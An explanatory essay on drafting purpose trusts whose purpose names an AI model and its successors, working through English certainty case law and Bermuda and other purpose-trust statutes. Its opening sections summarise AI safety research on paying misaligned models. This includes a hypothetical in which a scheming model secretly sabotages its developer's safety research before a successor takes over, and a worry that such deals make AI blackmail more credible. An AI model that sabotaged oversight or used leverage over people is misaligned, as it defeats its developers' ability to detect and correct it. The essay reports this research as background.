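# Drafting a trust purpose that identifies an AI model and its successors with legal certainty

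## What is a purpose trust, and why would one name an AI model?

A purpose trust is a legal arrangement in which a trustee holds property to carry out a stated purpose, such as maintaining a grave or keeping a family company together, rather than to benefit a particular person. Lawyers have argued about such trusts for two centuries, mostly because there is no beneficiary with an obvious reason to complain if the money is misspent. Since 2025, a few AI safety researchers have wanted something similar so that they can make promises to AI models and back them with money. A model can't own money, but a trust whose purpose mentions the model might work instead, provided its wording is clear enough for a trustee to follow and a court to check.

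### How a trust works

Suppose an AI developer transfers $1 million to a trust company and signs a trust deed, a document that sets out what the money is for. The developer is the settlor, the person or company that puts property into a trust. The trust company is the trustee, which holds the money and must use it according to the deed. In an ordinary trust, the settlor also names a beneficiary, the person who benefits. For example, the beneficiary might be the daughter of an employee who died, whose university fees the trustee must pay.

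The trustee now has the million in its own name and can bank or invest it, but it can't treat the money as its own. *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), reviews the features that a 1985 international treaty requires of a trust. The assets form a separate fund, outside the trustee's own estate, and the trustee has to account for what it does with them. So if the trust company goes bankrupt, its own creditors can't claim the money. A later chief executive of the developer who thinks the trust was a mistake can't take the money back either, unless the developer reserved a power to do so in the deed (the treaty lets settlors keep some powers). For anyone trying to make a promise believable, the main attraction of a trust is that they no longer have the money.

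English trusts date from about the 12th century. According to HCCH, they served people who could not manage property themselves, including knights away at war and mendicant friars, whom church law barred from owning any. The friars seem to be a partial precedent for an AI model, since they had the use of property that somebody else held. Unlike a model, which has nobody to petition, beneficiaries who thought a trustee had cheated them could petition the king and, in later centuries, the Lord Chancellor.

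### Why a model cannot be the beneficiary

The daughter can also enforce the trust. If the trustee spends her fees on itself, she can sue. Courts came to think that a trust needs someone like her, a rule lawyers call the beneficiary principle. Brown and Iwobi's *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (2025) traces it to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), in which a will left property for "benevolence and liberality". The court held the gift void because it was not charitable, and a court must be able to review what a trustee does and order a remedy when the trustee does it badly. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), another English judge reasoned that a trustee's duty requires somebody with a corresponding right to enforce it. The trust lawyer David Hayton, who dislikes the rule, compared the beneficiary's role in the orthodox view to that of a car's engine.

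Charities have always been an exception to the rule that a trust needs beneficiaries who can enforce it. No individual has a right to a charity's money, so in England the Attorney General, a law officer of the government, steps in when trustees misbehave. Brown and Iwobi take this as proof that the person who enforces a trust need not be the person who benefits from it, which seems right. This separation might also allow a trust deed to name an AI model in its purpose.

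A model can't take the daughter's place because it is not a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains legal personhood as the capacity to bear rights and duties. Humans and corporations have it, which is why a corporation can own a building and go to court over it. Four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have also legislated against AI personhood. A ban like the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it, but does not on its face stop a settlor from mentioning a model in a deed.

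A purpose trust avoids the problem because it has no beneficiary. The settlor writes down a purpose and appoints somebody to enforce it. Under the Maine Legislature's *§409. Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, for instance, a person whom the settlor appoints in the deed may enforce the trust. Where a statute permits this, the deed can name the model much as it would name a dog in a trust for the dog's upkeep. The dog owns nothing and cannot sue, but if the trustee stops buying dog food, a neighbour whom the settlor appointed can take the trustee to court.

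In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, the legal scholar Bridget Crawford (2026) observes that the law already permits trusts for animals, for cryopreserved remains and for non-charitable purposes generally. She thinks it "most likely" also permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions, chatbots that some people keep as friends. On this account, the beneficiary principle was a way to make sure that somebody with a legal claim monitored the trustee, rather than a deep theory about what property is for.

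Crawford has reservations about purpose trusts, though, because they push aside people with rights, leave trustees with a great deal of discretion, and raise questions about who ends up with wealth. Crawford would rename them and impose stricter duties, more oversight, and limits on how long they last and how much they can hold. Crawford's case also differs from the one here. Maintaining a chatbot is a well-defined task. Somebody pays for the servers, and an outsider can check whether the chatbot still runs. Doing what a model *wants* is much more open-ended, so the "most likely" that applies to maintaining a chatbot doesn't carry over to it.

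### Why anyone would promise money to a model

Interest in naming an AI model comes mainly from worry about misaligned models, meaning models with goals that their developers did not intend. In June 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out a way of bargaining with such models in *Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. A schemer is a misaligned model that hides its misalignment and acts strategically. In their example, set in 2028, a model called CoCo-Q secretly sabotages its developer's safety research. It knows it is too weak to seize power. The sabotage goes undetected, and within the year the developer deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris think the developer could have prevented this by offering CoCo-Q something in return for its help.

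In the proposed deal, the developer donates money to a foundation, earmarked for furthering CoCo-Q's interests. In return, CoCo-Q shows how it is misaligned, stops the sabotage and reports the security holes it knows about. The foundation's board of trustees represents the model's interests, except where doing so would be illegal or endanger humanity. The model and trustees decide together how to spend the money, perhaps on computing time for the model to think over its values or on a cause it favours. Most of the fund would stay invested for years, until people have better tools for judging whether the model kept its side of the deal.

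Redwood Research sees the central bottleneck as giving CoCo-Q a reason to believe any of this. A foundation helps somewhat, because the model then has to trust the foundation instead of the developer. But the three admit that binding trustees to represent an AI "might be pretty hard" because the legal system isn't built for it, so they would also choose trustees who care about the mission.

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, goes around the difficulty by asking less of the law. The scheme, which came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, runs like this:

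1. The models suggest people whom they trust to keep a promise.
2. The developer signs an ordinary contract with each of these people. The person publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer, and the developer owes that person a payment if the models behave well and would spend the money acceptably.
3. Each person separately promises the models to spend the payment as they ask.

A court would readily enforce the contract in step 2, since both parties are legal persons, but nothing enforces step 3. One commenter on the post argues that this matters less than it seems, because most of the credibility in any such deal will come from particular people who keep their word, and little from the legal mechanism.

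A purpose trust would sit between this and full legal rights for AIs. A court can hold the trustee to it, which it can't do with the promise in step 3, and nobody has to declare the model a person first. However, the trust's purpose must be worded precisely. A trusted friend can work out roughly what a model would have wanted and do that, but a trustee needs written terms to follow, and a judge needs them to decide whether the trustee complied.

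Researchers have already made small payments on a model's behalf without a trust. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic offered the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked, with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. The money may not have mattered, since offering it changed the model's behaviour no more than offering to pass the model's objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Researchers who pay promptly don't need a trust. A trust becomes useful when the payment is large and years away, because by then the staff who made the promise may have left and the developer may have withdrawn the model.

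Many people think this whole line of work is a mistake. Some readers of Nardo's proposal objected that it makes blackmail by AIs more credible, and that prominent researchers should not come to feel obligated to something that isn't human. Another reader pointed out that a developer controls most of what a model sees, so the model can't easily tell a real contract from a fake one. Trust deeds have the same problem, and better drafting can't fix it. A well-drafted deed can bind the trustee without giving the model reason to believe the deed is real.

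### What a model consists of

A deed has to identify a model in words, and the most basic thing it could identify is the model's weights. These are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, defines them in nearly the same way. In practice, the weights are a very large file or set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and a developer with millions of users runs many copies at once, each handling separate conversations.

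Training takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model's weights along the way, called checkpoints. One training run can produce many checkpoints, each slightly different from the next, and the version released to the public usually started as one of them.

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model's weights further, for instance on legal documents so that it drafts better contracts. The result is a new file of weights, which often differ only slightly from the originals. Anyone who has the original weights can make a fine-tune, including the original developer.

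A system prompt is text that a service's operator puts before each conversation, with instructions about tone, rules and sometimes the model's name. It doesn't change the weights, but the same weights can come across as quite different characters under different prompts. Many products also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and the means to plan over long tasks. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt that a bare network could ever have the capacities that make something a person, and they consider the network together with its scaffolding as the candidate instead. If they are right, whatever might one day have wishes worth honouring would include the scaffolding as well as the weights.

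### The Orin 3 deed

In another version of the example, the developer still has $1 million, but there is no daughter. Its model Orin 3 (a fictional one) helped it find flaws in the safety tests for its next model, Orin 4, and the developer promised something in return. It gives the million to the trust company under a deed that appoints someone to enforce the trust and states the purpose in one line, "to carry out the wishes of Orin 3 and its successors". Orin 3 is the named model, meaning the model the deed identifies as the one the trust is for. A trustee who had to spend money under that line would soon be stuck, even though it reads naturally and most people would say they understand it.

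"Orin 3" is a product name, and it could refer to the weights that the developer released on launch day, to whatever the developer sells as Orin 3 in a given month, with that month's system prompt and scaffolding, or even to the one conversation in which the model agreed to help. Transformer reports the same problem with AI deals in general, where nobody is sure whether an agreement with one chat binds the rest of the model. If the name refers to the conversation, the named model may have been gone almost as soon as the trust was signed. The developer can change who the trust is for by relabelling its products if the name refers to whatever is sold as Orin 3.

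It is also unclear which later models should count as successors. The developer may have trained Orin 4 from scratch, in which case it shares a brand with Orin 3 but no weights. A law firm's fine-tune has a different name but shares nearly all of Orin 3's weights. It isn't clear that Orin 3 would want either of them to have the money. In Redwood Research's story, the successor, CoCo-R, is the danger, and CoCo-Q is paid to help against it. The proposal also warns that two misaligned models will probably not share goals, and that a model that cares about itself gains nothing from a successor's good fortune. In a case like CoCo-Q's, adding "and its successors" to the trust's purpose could send the payment to the model that the deal was meant to guard against.

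The remaining difficulty is establishing the model's wishes. Orin 3 may give different answers on different days, or different answers under the developer's system prompt and a customer's. The trustee has to know whether to follow the model's requests at the time of the deal or its current ones, and whether its answers express wishes at all. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood, told Transformer that for a deal to work, it is enough if AIs act as though they can make one. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour, but a judge interpreting the word "wishes" might require more.

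If she decides that the line is too vague to apply, the trust fails. When a trust fails and the deed names no one else to take the property, the property returns to the settlor or the settlor's estate under what lawyers call a resulting trust. In *Morice*, the property went to the next of kin this way after the gift failed. The Orin 3 deed names no one else, so the $1 million would go back to the developer, which would then have both the money and Orin 3's help.

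## When does a court strike down a purpose as too vague?

A court strikes down a purpose when it can't tell from the deed what the trustee has to do. Under the rule lawyers call certainty of purpose, a trust's purpose must be clear enough for a trustee to carry out and a court to supervise. The court needs this clarity to enforce the trust. If the trust company in the Orin 3 example spent the $1 million on new offices, a judge would have to order it to put the money back and spend it properly, which she could only do if she knew what the purpose required.

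The rule goes back to the same dispute as the beneficiary principle, *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. The will let the Bishop choose the objects of "benevolence and liberality", and the next of kin's lawyers argued that no court could say what this trust was or carry it out. The Bishop disclaimed any personal interest in the money, but he lost. In 1804, Sir William Grant reasoned that "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership and not trust". On appeal in 1805, Lord Eldon held that a court must be able to correct a trustee who mismanages a trust and to run the trust itself if the trustee dies, and it can do neither unless it knows what the trust is for.

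### Vagueness and the missing enforcer

A purpose can be clear and still fail because nobody can enforce it. The playwright George Bernard Shaw left money to develop a forty-letter alphabet and to translate one of his plays into it. This purpose was precise, but the gift failed under the beneficiary principle, according to *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a note from the International Tax Planning Association (ITPA).

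In *Re Endacott* (1959), a man left £20,000 to the parish council of North Tawton "for the purpose of providing some useful memorial to myself". The council argued that these words only explained why he was giving it the money, so it could keep the gift free of any trust. The Court of Appeal held that the words did impose a trust, but that its purpose was too wide and uncertain. A bench, a bus shelter or a new roof for the village hall could each be a useful memorial, and nothing in the will would help a judge decide whether the council had chosen wrongly.

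The trust in *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) failed because nobody could enforce it and because its purposes were too vague. They included "the maintenance of good relations between nations" and the independence of newspapers. Appointing an enforcer would have solved only the first problem. She could have sued the trustees for funding a magazine she objected to, but the judge would still have had no standard for deciding whether they had breached the trust.

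Statutes like Maine's let a settlor appoint an enforcer, which addresses the problem in Shaw that nobody could enforce the trust. They don't by themselves cure the vagueness found in *Re Endacott*, and ITPA notes that most places with such statutes still require the purpose to be certain. The Orin 3 deed already appoints an enforcer, so the remaining threat is vagueness.

Charitable trusts are exempt from the certainty rule, but a developer can't get that exemption just by adding some charitable words to the deed. In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v Simpson* (1944), a will let executors choose among "charitable or benevolent" objects. The House of Lords held the whole bequest void because the executors could have spent all of it on benevolent objects that were not charitable, a class that courts had repeatedly found too uncertain. A deed "for charity or the wishes of Orin 3" would have the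 same problem.

### How clear a class has to be

Most of the detailed case law on vague words concerns classes of people whom a trustee may pay, rather than purposes. It doesn't fit purposes perfectly, and a Bermuda court heard argument on that point in 2022. But an English judge would probably still use it, because "successors" describes a class, even if its members are models that can't own anything.

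The older rule was the complete-list test. In *Inland Revenue v Broadway Cottages* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that a trust for whichever members of a class the trustees select is void unless somebody could, at least in principle, identify every member. The reasoning ran roughly like this:

1. If the trustees refuse to choose, the court must be able to carry out the trust for them.
2. A court has no business picking favourites, so all it can do is divide the money equally.
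3. It can't divide the money equally without knowing how many people there are.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected step 2 in *McPhail v Doulton* (1971). In 1941 Bertram Baden had set up a fund for a company's current and former staff and their relatives and dependants. After he died in 1960, his executors claimed that the deed was void, which would have returned the money to his estate. Nobody could have written a complete list of beneficiaries, because people kept joining the company, marrying and having children. Lord Wilberforce, for the majority, thought equal division was "surely the last thing the settlor ever intended", since it would probably give everyone too little to be useful. A court could instead appoint new trustees, or have representatives of the beneficiaries draw up a scheme. He also thought a competent trustee would never want a complete list, because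 it would contain little that he needed to know.

Lord Wilberforce replaced the earlier test with the "is or is not" test. A trust of this kind is valid if one can say with certainty whether any given individual is or is not a member of the class. Lord Hodson dissented because he thought that a court which approves a scheme of distribution makes a choice that the settlor gave only to the trustees.

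Lord Denning had earlier proposed a looser test for powers, which permit payments to people but don't require them. He would have upheld the clause if at least one person was clearly in the class. The Lords rejected that test. Klinck notes in the *Ottawa Law Review* that commentators have not always agreed on how the three tests differ in effect.

The complete-list test still applies where a deed fixes the shares. Wilde (2020), in *Can arbiters resolve conceptual uncertainty regarding trust beneficiaries?*, gives the example of a trust to divide property equally between the settlor's children, where the trustee can't work out a share without counting them. For an AI developer, this is a reason not to promise "equal shares for the benefit of Orin 3 and each of its successors", because nobody can count the successors once outsiders can make their own fine-tunes. A trustee with discretion over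 how to spend the money doesn't need to count them.

A class can also be too big. Wilberforce suggested, with some hesitation, that a trust for "all the residents of Greater London" might be unworkable even though its meaning is clear.

### Doubt about words and doubt about facts

The "is or is not" test is stricter about conceptual uncertainty than about evidential uncertainty. Conceptual uncertainty is doubt about what the words of the deed mean, while evidential uncertainty is doubt about the facts when that meaning is clear. In the Court of Appeal's *Re Tuck's Settlement* (1977), Lord Denning explained that a court discards a condition for conceptual uncertainty but never for evidential uncertainty, which it resolves as best it can on the available evidence.

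A standard illustration contrasts "first cousins" with people to whom somebody owes a moral obligation. A trustee may struggle to prove that a claimant is a first cousin, but she knows what evidence would prove it. She could read every letter between two people and still not know whether one owed the other a moral obligation.

Baden's fund returned to the Court of Appeal in *Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 2)* (1973), where three judges applied the new test. They accepted "relatives" and "dependants" as clear enough, even though both words have borderline cases, but each gave a different account of how much evidence a trust needs. As Wilde reads them, Lord Justice Sachs required none for the trust to be valid, but would treat a person as outside the class until somebody proved otherwise. Lord Justice Megaw wanted enough evidence to identify a substantial number of members, and Lord Justice Stamp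 seemed to want enough to identify all of them. Wilde concludes that the law requires at most what Megaw did, and most trusts would meet that easily.

Under *Re Hain's Settlement* (1961), a court tests certainty as things stood when the settlor declared the trust, and later events can't invalidate the trust. If a developer signs a clear deed and then loses its training records, the trust remains valid, but a model whose ancestry nobody can prove would not benefit from it.

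Austin argues in *Discretionary Trusts* (1980) that the line between words and facts should not matter this much, and would look instead at whether the trustees face real difficulty. Suppose a deed benefits anyone to whom X incurred a moral obligation in December 1977. The concept is vague, but X spent that month at sea on a yacht with Y, met nobody else, and fell overboard, and Y saved his life. Any trustee would know to pay Y. Now suppose a deed benefits everyone who bought a Vegemite sandwich at the law school canteen in the past ten years. The concept is clear, but the canteen gave no receipts, so the trustees could identify almost nobody. Austin would uphold the first trust and strike down the second.

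Austin's approach seems closer to Lord Eldon's reasoning in *Morice*, which concerned whether a court could run the trust. But relying on Austin's approach to draft a deed would be rash, because judges still go through a settlor's words one at a time.

### "Intelligent and promising young men"

In March 2024 the Royal Court of Jersey struck down the purpose of a will trust with assets of about £27 million as too vague. Jersey is a Channel Island whose trust law largely follows England's. Constantin Mattas, a doctor who died in Jersey in 1979, had wanted the Greek government to make interest-free loans for university study to "intelligent and promising young men" of the Greek Orthodox faith, born in Greece to Greek nationals.

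In *Representation of Equiom Trust (CI) Limited*, the court accepted "men", birth in Greece to Greek nationals, and Orthodox belief as certain enough, but found "intelligent", "promising" and "young" too uncertain (McGregor-Lowndes and Hannah, 2024). Carey Olsen's *Jersey Court saves charitable trust through severance* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes the argument over "young". The judge asked whether a man of 35 was young, and one suggestion was that the word covered anybody below the Greek retirement age. The will contained no objective criteria for deciding.

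Another argument was that the three adjectives only guided the choice among Orthodox Greek men, a class that was already clear. The court rejected this and gave every word equal weight. An English judge had rejected a similar argument in *Public Trustee v Butler* (2012), where "deserving relatives" was too vague, although "relatives" alone would have been clear enough.

The two cases differ on the word "promising". Law Journals' *Public Trustee v Butler & anr* reports that the judge in *Butler* thought, without having to decide, that the word was not uncertain in the context of educational scholarships. Twelve years later, a Jersey court found it fatally vague in another gift for students. A drafter who relies on an adjective therefore can't be sure how a judge will treat it, and that probably applies to "aligned", "similar" and "faithful" in a deed about AI models.

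The court still upheld Mattas's scholarship fund, which will receive the money once both of his nephews have died. Appleby's *Beware* (2024), from another law firm, explains that the court treated the fund as a charity, which doesn't need a class defined with certainty, and struck out a provision giving his nephews' descendants priority. To do so, it relied on an exception whose sources it admitted were "somewhat slender". A non-charitable deed like Orin 3's can't be saved this way.

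### Applying the test to "successor"

Suppose the trustee of the Orin 3 deed knows every fact about Orin 4, which shares Orin 3's brand but not its weights. The trustee still can't say whether Orin 4 is a "successor", because the word could mean either the next product in the range or a model descended from Orin 3's weights. The same problem arises with the law firm's fine-tune, which has the weights but not the brand. This kind of uncertainty, called conceptual uncertainty, can invalidate the purpose.

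A judge would first try to find a workable meaning. In 1881 Sir George Jessel warned his colleagues not to "repose on the easy pillow" of calling a will uncertain, and Lord Upjohn later told judges to use common sense to find a reasonable meaning, even in obscure language. The judge might look at the rest of the deed and conclude that the developer meant descendants of the weights, much as the Court of Appeal worked out a meaning for "relatives". That could happen, but relying on it would be risky with $1 million at stake, because "relatives" has a core that everybody agrees about, while the two ordinary meanings of "successor" can refer to entirely different models.

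Better wording could turn most of this uncertainty into doubt about facts. Suppose the deed defined a successor as "any model made by further training the weights that the developer released as Orin 3 on launch day". A trustee shown an unfamiliar model might not know where its weights came from, but would know what to find out, and technical tests of descent may supply the evidence.

A definition that depends on degree could make the purpose vague again. In *Clayton v Ramsden* (1943), the House of Lords refused to apply a condition about "Jewish parentage" because the testator had not indicated how much Jewish ancestry was enough. Lord Denning described the problem in *Re Tuck* by asking whether it was 100 per cent, 75 or 50. A deed that covers models "substantially based on" Orin 3 has the same weakness, since further training can change the weights a little or a lot. The other two judges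 in *Re Tuck* avoided this problem by reading "of Jewish blood" to mean *some* Jewish blood. A deed could take the same approach expressly, by covering every model whose training began from Orin 3's weights, however much the weights changed afterwards. This would include some models that barely resemble Orin 3, but a court would not have to decide how much resemblance is enough.

Where a deed mixes certain and uncertain classes, the whole trust fails under *Re Wright's Will Trusts*, a 1982 Court of Appeal decision. Wilde gives the example of "relatives and friends", where the uncertainty of "friends" makes the trust fail for the relatives too. The developer therefore shouldn't assume that a judge would cross out "and its successors" and keep the rest. If those words are too vague, the trust might fail even if the deed describes Orin 3 perfectly.

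Deals with models also often have conditions. Redwood Research's scheme delays much of the payment until people can judge whether the model kept its side of the deal. Courts tolerate a vague condition for receiving a gift, and will pay those who satisfy it on any reasonable test, but they require full certainty if the condition would take a gift away. Courts developed these rules for gifts to people, so they may not apply in quite the same way here. Still, it seems safer to write "the trustee shall spend the money once it is satisfied that Orin 3 disclosed the flaws it knew of" than to start spending and provide for forfeiture if Orin 3 turns out to have lied.

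### Can somebody else settle the doubt?

Because nobody knows what models will look like in ten years, a developer might prefer to leave "successor" undefined and have an expert decide each case as it comes up. The deed could provide for this with a determination clause, which lets a named person or body settle doubts about how the deed applies. The law is unsettled on whether such a clause can make vague wording certain enough to be valid.

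The leading case concerns a trust set up in 1912 by Sir Adolph Tuck, who had been made a baronet two years earlier. It benefited each later holder of the title, so long as he was of the Jewish faith and married to "an approved wife". She had to have at least one parent of Jewish blood and to have been brought up in the faith. If there was any doubt, either of two Chief Rabbis in London could settle the matter conclusively. In 1968 Sir Adolph's grandson Sir Bruce, who had divorced, married a woman who didn't qualify. If the trust was void, the fund would go back to Sir Adolph's estate.

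The lawyer attacking the trust argued that if the words were too vague for a court, they were too vague for a rabbi. The Court of Appeal upheld the trust, but its three judges dealt with this argument in different ways:

- Lord Denning rejected it. People who sign contracts often agree to accept the ruling of an architect or a valuer, and he saw no reason why a settlor couldn't do likewise. The ruling should stand unless the expert misbehaved or reached a wholly unreasonable decision.
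- Lord Russell found the words clear enough without the rabbis and declined to rule on the clause.
- Lord Justice Eveleigh doubted that a court would let a rabbi supply a meaning the settlor had left out. He thought Sir Adolph had done something else, which was to adopt the Chief Rabbi's own definition of the Jewish faith. The Chief Rabbi already knew what he meant by it, so there was nothing vague to cure.

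So only one appeal judge clearly said that a determination clause can cure conceptual uncertainty, and the result didn't depend on it.

Other judges have been less willing to let the trustees' opinion resolve uncertainty. In *Re Coxen* (1948), Mr Justice Jenkins remarked that making the trustees' opinion the test would not save an uncertain provision. In *Re Jones* (1953), a woman was to lose her income if, in the "uncontrolled opinion" of the trustee company, she had a "social or other relationship" with a particular person. The court held the condition void. In *Re Wright*, a gift to people and institutions that the trustees thought had helped the testatrix or her late husband also failed, although nobody in court argued that it was valid.

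Wilde points out that in all three cases the trustees decided for themselves, rather than an outside expert deciding. Some decisions and remarks also lean towards Denning's view. In *Re Coates* (1955) a judge upheld a widow's power to make gifts to friends she felt her husband had forgotten in his will. In *Re Leek* (1969) Lord Justice Harman said that "those with a moral claim" would be uncertain but those whom the trustees *consider* to have one would not.

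Wilde argues that a settlor should be free to appoint anyone as arbiter. He imagines an eccentric who leaves money to "my friends" and keeps an Official List of Friends on his living-room wall. A court could reasonably carry out the gift because the list shows whom he meant, even if we don't know what he meant by friendship. Wilde sees an arbiter's ruling as the same sort of evidence, because the settlor chose that person's decision as the proof of what he wanted.

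The comparison seems a bit strained. The list on the wall records the settlor's own choices, but an arbiter's ruling is someone else's choice, perhaps made years after the settlor died. Denning's safeguard, that a court can set aside a wholly unreasonable ruling, also works only if the concept has enough content for some rulings to be unreasonable. If "successor" could mean almost anything, almost no ruling would be unreasonable, and the arbiter would have something close to the uncontrollable power that Grant refused to call a trust in *Morice*.

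This matters more for AI models than it did for the Tucks, because a Chief Rabbi can draw on a long tradition of argument about who is Jewish, while an AI engineer has no comparable tradition about what makes one model the successor of another. Wilde separates *conceptual* expertise, such as the rabbi's, from *evidential* expertise, such as a widow's knowledge of who her husband's friends were. The engineer's expertise is mostly evidential. She can examine two sets of weights and give an informed opinion on whether one came from the other, but if the drafter hasn't chosen between brand and descent as the test, her opinion on which should count is worth little more than the trustee's. It would be sensible to define "successor" in the deed and let her decide only whether a particular model meets the definition. Even judges who distrust determination clauses should object less to that, since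 she would be finding facts.

Wilde would not advise settlors to rely on an arbiter to cure vague words either. The usual modern technique is to define a narrow class with certainty and give the trustees a power to add others individually later. The settlor can explain how to use that power in a separate letter, which doesn't have to pass any test of certainty. The Orin 3 deed could cover only the launch-day weights and let the trustee add later models by name. Wilde writes about trusts for people and deliberately excludes purpose trusts, so a court might not treat a power to add models in the same way. If the deed refers to a list of successors, the developer should make sure the list exists. One of the powers in *Butler* failed because it covered only people on a list, and nobody could meet that requirement.

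## How far do purpose-trust statutes relax the test?

Many US states and several offshore financial centres have passed statutes that allow trusts for non-charitable purposes. These statutes deal with the lack of a beneficiary in similar ways, but they differ in how vague a purpose they allow. A developer has some freedom to choose among them. Under Bermuda's *Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989*, the settlor's chosen law governs the trust, including its validity, so an AI company in California could sign a deed under Bermuda law with a Bermuda trust company.

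### Four ways to word the requirement

- In Bermuda the purpose must be "sufficiently certain to allow the trust to be carried out". It must also be lawful and not contrary to public policy.
- In the British Virgin Islands the purpose must be "specific, reasonable and possible", as Carey Olsen's *A guide to non-charitable purpose trusts in the British Virgin Islands* explains.
- In the Cayman Islands a "special trust" is not void merely because its objects are uncertain. A court can cure the uncertainty by reforming the trust, by settling a plan for running it, or in any other way it thinks appropriate.
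- Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many US states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for a valid non-charitable purpose "to be selected by the trustee".

Bermuda's statute, like that of the British Virgin Islands, used the adjectives "specific", "reasonable" and "possible" until 1998, when the legislature replaced them. A law reform committee had reported that "reasonable and possible" didn't seem to add anything, but "specific" may matter more. In *Re Russell* (1977), a court in Alberta had to decide whether a gift for a society's "religious, literary and educational" purposes was specific enough for a local statute. The judge adapted the "is or is not" test by asking whether anyone could say if a given use of the money would qualify, and decided that nobody could. Davern, who wrote about the British Virgin Islands statute in 2011, thought this approach would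 make the statute much less useful. If a court there followed Alberta anyway, the Orin 3 deed would be about as vulnerable as it is in England. Someone could also argue that it isn't "reasonable" to spend $1 million on what an AI model asked for.

A carelessly drafted trust is most likely to survive under the Cayman wording. A barrister in the Bermuda case described below said that a trust under that wording fails only if it is uncertain and nobody can find the settlor's general intention from admissible evidence. With the Orin 3 deed, a judge could read the developer's emails and perhaps the transcript of the deal. But she would be looking for the developer's intention, and she might find a plan that Orin 3 would have refused. The trust would then survive on terms that Orin 3 couldn't have known when it agreed to help.

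Section 409 has a similar drawback. Letting the trustee select the purpose can save a trust whose settlor left it vague, but the trustee may select something that Orin 3 never asked for, so the trust is a poor way to make Orin 3 a promise.

Courts have had few chances to interpret wording of this kind. The main exception seems to be the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Wong v Grand View Private Trust Company Limited* (2022), which devotes more than a hundred paragraphs to certainty.

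### The Wang family's trusts

The case concerned the fortune of two Taiwanese brothers, YC and YT Wang, who built the Formosa Plastics Group. Five Bermuda purpose trusts, declared between 2001 and 2013, held assets thought to be worth at least US$14 billion. The trusts were perpetual, and the brothers' descendants could not benefit from them.

YC's eldest son, Winston Wong, fell out with his father in 1996 and lost his place in the business. After YC and his brother died, Winston sued to set the trusts aside, and his cousin Tony Wang joined him. If the purposes were too vague, the assets would go back to the brothers' estates and then to their heirs. The relatives who defended the trusts were therefore arguing against their own financial interest, which the judge called unusual.

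After an 80-day trial held entirely by video, Wong lost on certainty for all five trusts. He had several other arguments, including that his father had misunderstood what he was setting up. He recovered his father's half of the assets in one trust on a separate ground.

Four of the deeds had similar purposes, some of them commercial. The trustees were to hold and vote shares in the group's companies, keep those companies growing, maintain their "long-term global competitive edge", and buy more shares as needed. More ambitiously, they were to tackle social problems "from their root", give back to society "that which we have taken from it", and help mankind, partly by supporting the hospital and colleges the brothers had founded. They were also "to implement and accomplish the Founders' Vision", a long statement of the brothers' beliefs in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start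 of a deed. The fifth trust, for China, had its own purposes, such as supporting the country's economic reforms.

In April 2001 a lawyer on the Bermuda team commented on an early draft that maintaining a "competitive edge" was perhaps not certain enough for the Act. The drafters kept the phrase and added some examples.

### What the two sides argued

Wong's barrister, Elspeth Talbot Rice, argued that Bermuda's legislature had adopted the ordinary test from the case law. "Sufficiently certain" closely resembles the language of *Re Astor*, where the judge required "a sufficient degree of certainty". On her account, the trustee and the court must be able to tell whether any particular use of the money falls within the purposes. The words must be clear, and the purposes must not be so wide that nobody could carry them out.

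She also argued that one invalid purpose would make the whole trust fail. The deeds told the trustees to pursue all the purposes, so trustees who could pursue only two of the five would not be carrying out the trust the brothers made. Anything looser, she said, would amount to giving the trustees the money with a request to do something good with it.

She asked whether the trustees could fund a war against the Taliban on the ground that it would raise the living standards of Afghan women, and whether they could fund a campaign against the Texas abortion law, or one to copy that law in other states. The brothers' "greatest wish" was for all residents of Taiwan to live together in harmony, and she pointed out that Taiwan has about 23.5 million people, far more than Greater London, whose residents Lord Wilberforce thought might be an unworkable class. If people could legitimately disagree about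 whether a payment was within the purposes, the brothers had not stated them clearly enough.

Mark Howard, for the trustees, argued that the Act should be read literally and that its test was practical. Purposes were certain enough if the trustees could carry out the trust by reference to them. He said the "is or is not" test works for people because their number is finite, but there may be endless ways to pursue a purpose, and nobody could sort every conceivable payment in advance. He didn't think it mattered that a clever lawyer could invent borderline cases. He also pointed out that, under the Act, trustees must be able to carry out "the trust", not each purpose in it.

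The trustees argued, as a fallback, that the court could ignore any purpose that was too vague and keep the others, or use its statutory power to vary the purposes. Failing that, they argued that they could rewrite the purposes themselves under an amendment clause in each deed.

On the second day, the judge, Assistant Justice Kawaley, suggested that a court should view these purposes through "a slightly more rose-tinted lens" than the older cases used. Talbot Rice replied that the reason for the rule was the same under the statute, because trustees and judges still had to know what the trustees could do. Kawaley later called this reply persuasive and principled, but he decided the point against her.

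### The two questions

Kawaley accepted that the Act's wording came from the case law, and he adopted much of Talbot Rice's test. He then added a second question, which gives the Supreme Court of Bermuda test its leniency:

1. Can the trustee and the court tell whether a proposed payment or other action is within the purposes? (Nobody needs a complete list of what is.)
2. If they can't, can the trustee still carry out the trust?

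A trust fails only if the answer to both questions is no. Kawaley held that England's all-or-nothing rule doesn't apply to Bermuda purpose trusts, because the Act concerns the trust as a whole. A trustee with four clear purposes and one obscure purpose can probably carry out the clear ones.

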